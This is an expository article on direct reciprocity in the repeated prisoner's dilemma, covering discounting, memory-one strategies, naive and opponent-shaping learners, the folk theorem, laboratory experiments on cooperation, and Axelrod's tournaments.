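# Reciprocity and cooperation among learning agents in repeated interaction: myopic and forward-looking learning

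## The repeated dilemma, strategies and learning rules

Direct reciprocity means cooperating more with a partner who has cooperated with you than with one who has not. It requires repeated meetings. Two agents who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other, so even a selfish agent may do well to cooperate. Game theorists have known since the early 1950s that this kind of cooperation can be stable. It is less clear whether self-interested agents reach it when each has to learn a strategy by trial and error. That depends in large part on how they learn, and in particular on whether a learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the world or takes into account that the partner is learning too.

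The question of learning in the prisoner's dilemma is as old as the game itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation wanted to know whether people would learn to reach the outcome that theory singled out. Early in 1950 they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The simplest prisoner's dilemma is the donation game.

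### The donation game

Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Cooperating costs the cooperator *c* and gives the partner a larger amount, *b*. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. The running example uses *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, as in the main simulations of *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022). In each cell below, the first number is your payoff and the second is your partner's.

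| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **You defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If your partner cooperates, you get 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If your partner defects, you get −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Either way, you get 1 more by defecting, because you avoid the cost of cooperating, which is 1. The same holds for your partner, so two players who reason this way get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only combination of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

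If you cooperate with probability *p* and your partner with probability *q*, your expected payoff in the game is 2*q* − *p*. Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1, and your partner's cooperation raises it by 2. In a single round *p* doesn't affect *q*, so the best *p* is 0. Repetition matters because it can make *q* depend on *p*.

The general definition of a prisoner's dilemma requires only that a lone defector earn more than mutual cooperators, who earn more than mutual defectors, who earn more than a lone cooperator. Many authors also require that mutual cooperation pay more than taking turns at exploiting each other (in the running game, turn-taking averages 0.5 per round against 1). In the version with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments of the early 1980s, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. In the donation game,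 the gain is the same against both. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, which are the running payoffs minus 2. Subtracting a constant from every payoff changes no comparison between strategies, so adding 2 per round converts the paper's results to the running game.

### Repetition and the discount factor

In a repeated game the same players play the same game round after round, and after each round both see what the other did. To compare one stream of payoffs with another, an agent needs a single number for each stream. The usual choice is the discounted return,

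*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

where *r*ₜ is the payoff in round *t*, counting from 0, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

The discount factor can be read in two ways. It can measure patience, as in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes it as how much agents value future rewards. It can also be the probability that another round follows the present one, as in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017). The agent then cares about all rounds equally but cannot count on their taking place. Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Repeated Games*, give both readings and note that the analysis is the same for each. This is because, if each round leads to another with probability γ, the players reach round *t* with probability γᵗ, so the payoff of that round has weight γᵗ in the expected total, just as it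 does for an impatient agent in an endless game. John Nash had already made this point in his comments on a draft of Flood's report.

With γ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average. If both players always cooperate, each gets a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and if both always defect, each gets 0. Authors often multiply returns by 1 − γ to put them on the scale of a single round, which here gives 1 and 0.

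### Strategies with one round of memory

A strategy is a rule for how to act after each history of play; machine-learning researchers call it a policy. The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of rounds, so most of the theory covers only memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe such a strategy completely: *p*₀ for the first round, and *p*CC, *p*CD, *p*DC and *p*DD for later rounds. The first letter is the player's own last action and the second is the partner's, so *p*CD is the probability of cooperating after the player cooperated and the partner defected.

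| Strategy | *p*₀ | *p*CC | *p*CD | *p*DC | *p*DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. This means it repeats its last move after a good payoff (2 or 1) and changes it after a bad one (0 or −1), so it is also called win-stay, lose-shift.

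The three conditional strategies behave much alike while everyone cooperates, but differently after a mistake. Suppose two players with the same strategy have been cooperating and one defects once by accident. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting, each copying the other's last move, until another accident interrupts the pattern. Two grim-trigger players defect for the rest of the game. Two Pavlov players both defect in the next round and, because their actions matched, return to cooperation in the round after that.

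The entries can also lie strictly between 0 and 1. One example in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) is generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability 1 − *c*/*b* (one half in the running game) after the other player defects. Tit-for-tat and its generous variant belong to the smaller class of reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's last action (*p*CC = *p*DC and *p*CD = *p*DD). Grim trigger and Pavlov are not reactive because they also depend on the player's own last action.

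Five numbers per player are enough to compute expected returns exactly. Suppose your partner's strategy is *q*₀, *q*CC and so on. After a round in which you cooperated and your partner defected, you both cooperate next with probability *p*CD × *q*DC, because the round was DC from your partner's side. Sixteen such products form a table *M* of the chances of moving from each of the four outcomes to each of the others. Let *v* be the row of chances of the four outcomes in the first round and *r* the column of your payoffs (1, −1, 2, 0). Your expected return is then *v*(*I* − γ*M*)⁻¹*r*, where *I* is the identity matrix and the inverse adds up all the discounted rounds. For example, tit-for-tat against always-defect loses 1 in the first round and gets 0 from then on, while the defector gets 2 and then 0.

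Restricting strategies to one round of memory excludes some simple ones, such as forgiving the first defection and retaliating only after two in a row. Foerster and colleagues defend the restriction with William Press and Freeman Dyson's result that a player with a good memory-one strategy can in effect force the game to be played with one round of memory. McAvoy and colleagues add that memory-one strategies approximate human behaviour in economic experiments reasonably well.

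### From strategies to learning rules

An agent's strategy determines what it does in the next round, and its learning rule determines how that strategy changes with experience. Tit-for-tat responds to what the partner does, but it is a strategy rather than a learning rule, because the five numbers that define it stay the same however the game goes.

McAvoy and colleagues build a learning rule from four parts: the strategies the learner may start with, a way of generating alternatives, one or more objectives, and a rule for which objective currently has priority. Their simplest example is the "selfish learner", which occasionally considers a slightly altered version of its strategy and switches if that version would earn more against the partner's current strategy. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* likewise separates a short time scale, on which individuals play with fixed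 strategies, from a long one, on which they revise them.

Machine learning mostly replaces the random search with gradient ascent. The expected return is a function of the agent's five probabilities, and its gradient tells the agent, for each of them, whether a small increase would raise or lower the return, and how steeply. The agent moves all five a little in the direction that raises the return fastest, and then does the same again from the new position. In symbols, with θ¹ for the agent's own parameters, θ² for the partner's, *V*¹ for the agent's expected return and δ for the size of the step, the update is

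θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇*V*¹(θ¹, θ²),

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θ¹ alone. In the single-round game, where the return is 2*q* − *p*, the gradient with respect to *p* is −1 whatever *q* is, and so every step lowers *p* until it reaches 0. The parameters can also be the weights of a neural network, in which case the agent usually has to estimate the gradient from samples of play.

An agent that plays against a learner has reason to care about both the remaining rounds of the current match and later matches, in which the learner may have changed its strategy. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives the example of two researchers, Alice and Bob, who meet regularly and can each share or withhold their results. Here, their payoffs are those of the running example, and each joint project is one match, in which each meeting leads to another with probability 0.9. Both researchers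 reconsider their strategies between projects, and Bob starts with tit-for-tat.

During the first project Alice might withhold once and then go back to sharing. She gains 1 at that meeting (2 instead of 1), but at the next meeting Bob withholds in return and she loses 2 (−1 instead of 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, the total change is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so she ends up worse off, though she would gain if the discount factor were small enough. Bob's response involves no learning, since his strategy already prescribed it. Later rounds, in which the partner reacts by the strategy it already has, are the first future.

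The second future begins when the project ends. Suppose that Bob now considers always-defect, and adopts it if it would have brought him more against the strategy Alice has been playing. While Bob plays tit-for-tat, Alice gets 10 whether she always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat herself, but her choice affects what Bob does next. If she always cooperates, always-defect would have brought him 20 instead of 10, so he switches, and she gets −10 from her next project if she keeps cooperating. If she plays tit-for-tat, always-defect would have brought him only 2, so he keeps his strategy and she gets another 10. The difference of 20 comes entirely from the change in Bob's strategy, so Alice could not have seen it by looking only at the rounds of the first project.

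A naive learner, which improves its payoff as if its partner's strategy were fixed, has no reason to prefer either of these two strategies. An agent that picks tit-for-tat because of what Bob will learn from it engages in opponent shaping. The discount factor sets the weight of later rounds within a match, so it does not distinguish the two kinds of agent. Even a very patient agent can ignore how its partner's strategy will update. Foerster and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.96, close to full patience, and trained pairs of naive learners by gradient ascent, using the exact gradient of their returns. After training, the learners averaged 0.02 per round in the running payoffs, which is almost complete defection.

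The line between a strategy and a learning rule depends on where the game is taken to end. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) treat a long series of matches as a single episode and train one policy with memory of the whole series. Adjusting to the partner between matches, which would otherwise require a learning rule, is then part of the policy. The partner's updates become part of the environment, so planning for the partner's future learning becomes planning for later rounds of one longer game.

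Equilibrium analysis alone is not enough to predict where learning will end. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, always-defect against itself is a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, and so is tit-for-tat against itself if future rewards count for enough. Tit-for-tat gives both players a much higher return. Which equilibrium a pair of learners reaches depends on their starting strategies and how each of them learns. McAvoy and colleagues started 100,000 pairs of selfish learners from random memory-one strategies, and about 6% ended in mutual cooperation, while the great majority ended in mutual defection. Geng and colleagues found that agents that learn the value of each action from its rewards reliably arrived at Pavlov in simulation. Neither kind of learner models its partner's learning. The two results are compatible because the learning rules and the games differ. Geng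 and colleagues' condition for Pavlov to be stable requires a benefit of more than twice the cost, and the running game falls just short of that.

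## When an expected future makes cooperation worth its cost

Withholding once from Bob, who was playing tit-for-tat, lowered Alice's total discounted payoff by 0.8 at a discount factor of 0.9, but would have raised that payoff at any discount factor γ below 1/2. The case for cooperation among selfish agents depends mostly on whether they give future payoffs enough weight. It also assumes that Alice and Bob will keep meeting, that neither knows which meeting will be the last, that each can see what the other did, and that Bob reciprocates.

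### How patient the players have to be

Suppose your partner plays grim trigger. If you always cooperate, you get 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). If you defect in the first round, you get 2, and at most 0 in every later round, because your partner never cooperates again. Waiting before you defect doesn't help, since you face the same choice every round while you both cooperate. You therefore do best to cooperate if 1/(1 − γ) is at least 2, that is, if γ is at least 1/2. With a general benefit *b* and cost *c*, the condition is (*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ) ≥ *b*, or γ ≥ *c*/*b*. Permanent defection is the worst a partner can do to you, so no strategy can make constant mutual cooperation stable below this threshold.

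Against tit-for-tat the threshold is again 1/2, for a slightly different reason. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, each time you cooperate you lose 1 now and gain 2 in the next round, when your partner cooperates in return. That gain is worth 2γ now, so cooperating in every round is best when γ is above 1/2, and never cooperating is best when γ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every way of playing earns the same return of 2.

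The two thresholds agree because, in the donation game, cooperating lowers your payoff by the same amount whether your partner cooperates or defects. They differ with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against grim trigger, you compare 3/(1 − γ) from cooperating with 5 + γ/(1 − γ) from defecting, and the threshold is still 1/2. Against tit-for-tat, you can also alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next while your partner retaliates. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − γ²), and always cooperating does at least as well only if γ is 2/3 or more. At γ = 0.6, always cooperating earns 7.5, always defecting 6.5 and alternating about 7.8. Defecting against a cooperating tit-for-tat player gains you 2, and you lose only 1 by cooperating in the next round to restore its cooperation, whereas grim trigger never cooperates again after you defect.

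It also matters whether a player would want to carry out its threat. After a defection, two grim-trigger players both defect forever, and neither could gain by cooperating with a partner who never will. Such a pair of strategies is subgame perfect, meaning that each is a best reply to the other after every history, including those that would not arise if both players followed their strategies. Tit-for-tat generally lacks this property. If your tit-for-tat partner defects once by mistake in the running game, retaliating starts a series of alternating defections, and for any γ above 1/2 you would earn more by continuing to cooperate.

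### What the folk theorem permits

Grim trigger can support much more than mutual cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. It concerns average payoffs per round, which are returns multiplied by 1 − γ. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it. Each player also has a floor, the highest payoff it can secure when its partner plays to minimize that payoff. In the donation game the floor is 0, because the partner can always defect and the player's best reply is to defect as well.

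In the two-player case of the theorem, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than its floor has a threshold discount factor below 1. For every discount factor above that threshold, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs.

Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 1, meets the condition. Very unequal arrangements also meet it, in which one player averages almost 1.5 and the other barely more than 0. For example, Bob could always share while Alice withholds at every third meeting, with both understanding that any other refusal to share ends all sharing. Alice then averages 4/3 per meeting and Bob 1/3. With γ = 0.9 this is an equilibrium, because Bob would get even less by refusing. Always-defect against itself is also an equilibrium, at every discount factor.

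The theorem thus gives no reason to expect cooperation over any of the alternatives, and it does not explain how players would reach the same equilibrium. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of the experiments on this question, quotes the economist Jean Tirole calling the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Economists have often dealt with it by assuming that players coordinate on an equilibrium that is efficient for them, but the experiments in the survey contradict that assumption.

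### A last round that both players know

Suppose Alice and Bob know they will meet exactly ten times. At the tenth meeting they have no future to protect, so both withhold, whatever happened before. Nothing they do at the ninth meeting can change that, so they withhold then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. This argument, called backward induction, shows that defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium for a match of any known length. A random ending blocks the argument at its first step, because no round is certain to be the last. If another round always follows with probability 0.9, the players expect as many further rounds after round ten as they did after round one.

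People still often cooperate in matches of known length. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) note in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that, after more than half a century of experiments, it was still unclear whether people cooperate less as they gain experience. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson offered an early theoretical explanation in 1982. As Embrey and colleagues recount, the four showed that players can cooperate for a number of rounds in equilibrium if they are unsure about their partner's type, meaning the strategies available to the partner or the partner's true payoffs.

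Even a small chance that your partner will reciprocate can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose you think your partner in a ten-round match plays grim trigger to the end with probability *x*, and otherwise defects from the start. If you play grim trigger, you get 10 from the first kind of partner and −1 from the second. If you always defect, you get 2 from the first and 0 from the second. Grim trigger does better when 10*x* − (1 − *x*) is more than 2*x*, which means *x* must be above 1/9. In a match of 100 rounds, *x* only has to be above 1/99.

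This calculation understates the case for cooperating, because a selfish partner who reasons the same way does better by passing for a reciprocator than by defecting from the start. Doing so keeps you cooperating until near the end, so defection is confined to the last rounds. The argument depends on some chance that your partner is a reciprocator, since a chance that it cooperates unconditionally gives you no reason to cooperate.

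### Actions that a partner sees only imperfectly

Retaliation also depends on knowing what the partner did. Suppose the players see neither each other's actions nor their own payoffs until the match is over. After each round, both get the same report, which reads either "someone defected" or "no one defected" and is wrong with probability ε. Two grim-trigger players who rely on these reports will eventually stop cooperating because of a false alarm, and a defector will sometimes escape punishment.

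Let *V* be the return from cooperating while no report has yet mentioned a defection. Then *V* = 1 + γ(1 − ε)*V*, whereas defecting once returns 2 + γε*V*. Cooperating is at least as good when γ ≥ 1/(2 − 3ε). This threshold is 0.5 if the reports are always right and 0.59 if one in ten is wrong. If one in three is wrong, the threshold reaches 1, so no amount of patience is enough. Errors also reduce returns above the threshold. With γ = 0.9, an error rate of one in ten lowers each cooperator's return from 10 to about 5.3.

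An experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette agrees with the direction of this result. In it, people cooperated less as a public signal about play became noisier.

### Partners who can leave

If partners separate after every round, the victim of a defection cannot retaliate against the defector. John Duffy and Jack Ochs tested the effect of changing partners with a continuation probability of 0.9. Dal Bó reports that people cooperated 55% of the time with a fixed partner and 6% of the time when the experimenters rematched them at random after each round.

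The freedom to leave a partner creates a similar problem. If newcomers can count on immediate cooperation, an agent that defects and leaves after every round gets 2 per round, while a loyal cooperator gets 1. Starting again with someone new therefore has to lower an agent's payoff. Agents can do this by defecting for a while against each new partner, which game theorists call a hazing period. In the running game, one round of hazing is too little. An agent that exploits each partner once and then moves on gets 2, 0, 2, 0, ..., which is worth more than getting 1 every round for any γ below 1. With two rounds of hazing, the sequence becomes 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, ..., and staying loyal is the better choice once γ is about 0.62 or higher.

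Agents can learn hazing on their own. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) simulated 20 Q-learners playing for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in episodes of 20 rounds. A Q-learner estimates the return from each action in each situation and chooses the actions with higher estimates more often. After each round, either partner could end the pairing, and the program then matched the free agents at random. An agent had no information about a new partner, but from their second round together it could respond to the partner's previous move.

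Within about 100 episodes, the agents learned to defect against strangers. Most then either stayed with a new partner whatever it did, or left only if it had cooperated while they defected. Much later, they learned to leave partners who defected in later rounds and to stay with those who cooperated. Once leaving had become a punishment, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation replaced defection in established pairs. Cooperation reached about 75% after 5 million episodes, or 100 million rounds per agent. When the program rematched agents at random instead, they quickly learned to defect.

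One round of hazing should not have been enough to sustain cooperation. With these payoffs and no discounting, an agent that keeps exploiting partners and leaving averages 3 per round, the same as a loyal cooperator. Russell and colleagues note that, in theory, such short policies have no cooperative equilibrium when two players simply restart after a deviation. In a population, however, cooperators pair up and stay together, so an agent that leaves is likely to meet other defectors and lose more than it would from a single bad round. The result also depends on what the agents can represent. When they could distinguish a third stage of a relationship, many defected in the first two, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60%.

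Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, emphasises that the scope for cooperation in large groups depends on who meets whom, what agents can find out, and which rewards and punishments are available. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, varied what agents could find out about each other. In each round, each of 30 Q-learners chose a partner, who could not refuse. Each agent remembered only the last action it knew of for each of the others. When agents knew only how others had treated them, the most common outcome was for one agent to exploit the other. When one randomly chosen bystander also watched each game, mutual cooperation rose to more than 90%, and most agents ended up playing tit-for-tat.

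With 50 agents and one observer per game, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, and adding a second observer brought it back above 90%. Raising the rate of random exploration from 1% to 5% kept mutual cooperation below 80%, because more agents became unconditional cooperators and the population became less resistant to defectors.

The agents of Russell and colleagues cooperated without any information about strangers, while those of Leung and colleagues needed some. A likely reason is that partners in the second study could not refuse to interact, so a defector could keep choosing the same victims. Other agents could avoid or punish the defector only if they had learned what it did.

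### How many reciprocators it takes

Even two patient players in a lasting pair have to decide what to do before they know each other's strategy. Suppose that a share *x* of possible partners plays grim trigger and the rest always defect. Against a grim-trigger partner, playing grim trigger yourself brings 1/(1 − γ) − 2 more than always defecting. Against a defector it brings 1 less, because you cooperate in the first round for nothing. Grim trigger is at least as good on average when

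*x* (1/(1 − γ) − 2) ≥ 1 − *x*, which simplifies to *x* ≥ (1 − γ)/γ.

| Discount factor | Average rounds per match | Share of grim-trigger partners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/9 |

At 0.5, the threshold derived earlier, cooperating does no worse than defecting if you are certain your partner will reciprocate, but any doubt makes defection better. At 0.9, one reciprocator in nine is enough to support cooperation, the same as in the ten-round match with a known end. The results don't change if tit-for-tat replaces grim trigger, because each strategy earns the same against its own kind and against defectors as the other does.

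Dal Bó and Fréchette use this share to measure how well cooperation withstands uncertainty about the partner. If players gradually move to whichever of the two strategies earns more, a population that starts below this share ends in defection, and one that starts above it ends in cooperation. Cooperation is called "risk dominant" if grim trigger would be the better choice when half of all partners used it. In the running game, this requires a discount factor of at least 2/3.

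The loss from being exploited matters here, although it doesn't affect the threshold for grim trigger. In one experiment in the survey, with a continuation probability of 0.75, a lone cooperator lost 8 instead of 1 on the scale of the running game. The other payoffs were the same, so the threshold was still 1/2. But the share of reciprocators needed was 4/5 instead of 1/3, and people cooperated very little.

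### What people learn from one match to the next

Dal Bó designed an experiment to separate the effect of open-ended play from the effect of playing more rounds. He had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half of the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the match continued, with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4 depending on the treatment. In the other half, matches had a known length of one, two or four rounds, equal to the average lengths of the corresponding random matches. No two students met in more than one match. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in each round, leaving out the first three matches of each treatment.

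| Type of match | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with probability 3/4 | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Four rounds, known in advance | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| Continues with probability 1/2 | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Two rounds, known in advance | 13 | 7 | | |

In treatments with the same expected number of rounds, players cooperated more in the first round when they did not know which round would be the last. In games known to last four rounds, cooperation by the final round was about as rare as in single-round games, around 10%.

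Dal Bó also compared two similar sets of payoffs at a continuation probability of 1/2. The threshold for cooperation was 0.54 with the first set and 0.45 with the second, so cooperation could be an equilibrium only with the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and in 19% with the second. This is good evidence that people respond to whether cooperation can be an equilibrium. With the second set, grim trigger would have been worthwhile only if at least seven in eight partners had used it, which helps to explain why 19% is still low.

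Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 participants from 15 papers and found that the continuation probability affects cooperation more as people gain experience. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising this probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in people's first match, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, in which people played a single match per treatment, had found only weak effects.

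With experience, people also come to cooperate more in games where cooperation is risk dominant than in games where it is only an equilibrium. By the seventh match, they opened with cooperation 56% of the time where it was risk dominant and 16% of the time where it wasn't. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, they cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. Most people still defected in some of the games where cooperation was risk dominant.

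People were 12 percentage points more likely to open a match with cooperation if their partner in the previous match, usually a different person, had done so. They were also about 6 points more likely to open with cooperation after a match of 15 rounds than after one of 5. Misjudging how long matches last probably explains little of this second difference, because most people whom Dal Bó asked had a good idea of the average length.

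One of the pooled experiments, by Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak, used payoffs proportional to those of the running game and a continuation probability of 3/4. Dal Bó and Fréchette report the shares of strategies that researchers inferred from people's choices: 40% tit-for-tat, 21% grim trigger, 30% always-defect, and 9% a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, the reciprocal strategies that start by cooperating, thus made up 61%, well above the one third required by the formula. Pavlov, which the Q-learners of Geng and colleagues reliably learned, was never common among people in these experiments.

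Embrey and colleagues studied matches of known length by reanalysing five earlier experiments and running a new one. In the new experiment, students played 20 or 30 matches of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation easier or harder. For cooperation to be worthwhile, four rounds with the easier payoffs and eight with the harder ones required about the same share of grim-trigger partners, roughly 0.4. Opening cooperation rates in these two conditions were statistically indistinguishable, mostly between 40% and 60%. If people cooperate in long matches because it is hard to reason back through many rounds, the eight-round matches should have started with more cooperation. Opening cooperation climbed to nearly 90% with eight rounds and the easier payoffs, and declined with four rounds and the harder payoffs.

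People moved toward backward induction, but slowly. They learned to use threshold strategies, which cooperate with a cooperative partner up to a certain round and then defect. The best reply to a partner who starts defecting in round six is to start in round five, so players who used these strategies first defected earlier as they gained experience. In the most cooperative treatment, cooperation dropped after the sixth round in early matches and after the fourth or fifth in later ones. First-round cooperation was still not falling after 30 matches.

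Cooperation doesn't require much foresight. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, simulated learners who change only how they open a match, and predicted cooperation rates at least as well as more complicated models did. A simulated player who earns a positive total in a match becomes more likely to open with the same action again, whether cooperation or defection, in proportion to that total. After the opening round, every player follows the same fixed rule, cooperating almost always if both players did so in the last round, about a third of the time if only one did, and almost never if neither did.

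With the average parameters that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder estimated, a newcomer to the running game at a continuation probability of 0.75 opens with cooperation 46% of the time. This rises to 64% after four rounds of mutual cooperation, but falls to 37% if the player instead exploits a cooperator once and both then defect. Longer matches reward cooperative openings more, so the simulated players learn to respond to the continuation probability without calculating a threshold or predicting what a partner will do. But the fixed rule for later rounds already contains reciprocity, so the model can't explain how people acquired it.

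This work used data from 161 experimental sessions. Cooperation averaged 10.5% in sessions where it could not be an equilibrium, 18.6% where it could be but was not risk dominant, and 53.6% where it was risk dominant. Cooperation in the opening round tended to rise over a session only if the discount factor exceeded the risk-dominance threshold by more than 0.15. In the running game, a discount factor of 0.9 meets this condition but 0.75 does not.

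For games in between, groups may end up with very different cooperation rates even after very long experience. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated groups of 14 players over 10,000 matches of a game whose discount factor was 0.11 above the risk-dominance threshold. The middle 90% of the groups ended with cooperation rates from 0% to 79%. All the players used the same learning rule and played the same game, so the groups differed only by chance, such as in their members' opening moves and the lengths of their matches.

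## How reciprocal strategies change a partner's incentives

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both make cooperation worthwhile for a patient partner, and both always respond to defection with defection. Most people are less consistent. If Bob only sometimes withholds after Alice has withheld, she may still have a reason to share, depending on how much more likely he is to share after she has shared than after she has withheld.

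### The response difference

Suppose your partner's next action depends only on your last one. Your partner cooperates with probability *p*C after you cooperate and *p*D after you defect. The response difference, *d* = *p*C − *p*D, is how much more likely your partner is to cooperate after you cooperate than after you defect. Direct reciprocity means that *d* is positive.

Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 in the current round. It also raises the chance that your partner cooperates in the next round by *d*, and your partner's cooperation is worth 2 to you, so you gain 2*d* one round later, or 2γ*d* after discounting. There is no later effect, because your partner responds only to your most recent action. Each act of cooperation therefore changes your return by 2γ*d* − 1, regardless of what you do in other rounds. You do best to cooperate in every round if 2γ*d* is more than 1, and never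 to cooperate if it is less. For a general benefit *b* and cost *c*, the condition for cooperating is γ*d* > *c*/*b*.

For tit-for-tat, *d* is 1, which gives the familiar threshold of γ = 1/2. At a discount factor of 0.96, *d* must exceed 1/1.92, or about 0.52. Even a player who doesn't discount needs a partner with a response difference above 1/2.

A partner who always cooperates after you cooperate can therefore forgive some defections and still give you an incentive to cooperate, as long as *p*D stays below 1 − *c*/(γ*b*). *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* describes this limit as the maximum generosity that cooperators should have. At γ = 0.96 the limit is 0.48, so generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness of one half is slightly too generous. Each act of cooperation then lowers your payoff by 1 and returns only 0.96. The usual formula for its forgiveness, 1 − *c*/*b*,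 fits a game without discounting, and even there it leaves you indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

Someone who always cooperates gives their partner no incentive to cooperate. Their response difference is 0, as it is for someone who always defects or tosses a coin. Suppose one partner cooperates with probability 0.9 after you cooperate and 0.6 after you defect, and for a second partner the probabilities are 0.6 and 0. The first is more likely to cooperate in both cases, but the response difference is only 0.3, so you do best to defect, and you earn 1.2 per round. The second has a response difference of 0.6, so with little discounting you do best to cooperate, though you earn only 0.2 per round and would rather have the first partner.

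If your partner's strategy also depends on its own last action, the response difference can vary from round to round. For a Pavlov player, the difference is 1 after it cooperates and −1 after it defects, because after defecting it returns to cooperation only if you defected too. If you always defect against Pavlov in the running game, you get 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. With any discounting, this is worth slightly more than getting 1 every round, so the running game narrowly fails the condition for Pavlov to be stable.

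A player with a longer memory can spread the penalty for defection over several rounds. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studied strategies that never defect first and to which full cooperation is a best reply, in a game without discounting. If such a strategy counts the partner's defections in the last *n* rounds, its probability of cooperating must fall by at least *c*/(*nb*) for each one. With a memory of two rounds, the running game therefore allows a probability of at most 3/4 after one defection and 1/2 after two. Tit-for-two-tats breaks the first limit because it retaliates only after two defections in a row. A partner can defect every second round without provoking retaliation, and average 1.5 per round.

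### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had worked on the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for playing it. He received 14. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504, according to the scores in Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.)

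Axelrod then held a second tournament with 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again. The entrants had his detailed analysis of the first tournament. Each pair of programs played five matches, which averaged 151 rounds, and the entrants did not know the lengths in advance.

Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any of its partners. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it can never be the lone defector more often than its partner is, and the best it can do in a match is draw. In the first tournament, one program outscored 12 of its 14 rivals and still finished eleventh. Against tit-for-tat, that program got 285 points and tit-for-tat got 280, when both could have had 600. Axelrod ranked programs by total points, so a narrow win in a match full of defections added far fewer points than a draw in a cooperative one. Tit-for-tat has the largest possible response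 difference, which makes cooperation the better choice for any partner patient enough to respond to it, and many partners did cooperate, which raised its total.

The eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places. Each scored about 600 points against each of the others, so their order depended on how they did against the remaining programs. Two lower-ranked programs, which Axelrod called "kingmakers", largely determined that order. Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against each of them, while the seventh-place program scored 307 and 207. Those two matches gave tit-for-tat a 680-point advantage, more than its overall lead of 466 over that program. To get these scores, tit-for-tat had to resume cooperation as well as retaliate. It cooperates again as soon as its partner does, so a partner that has tried defecting loses few points by returning to cooperation.

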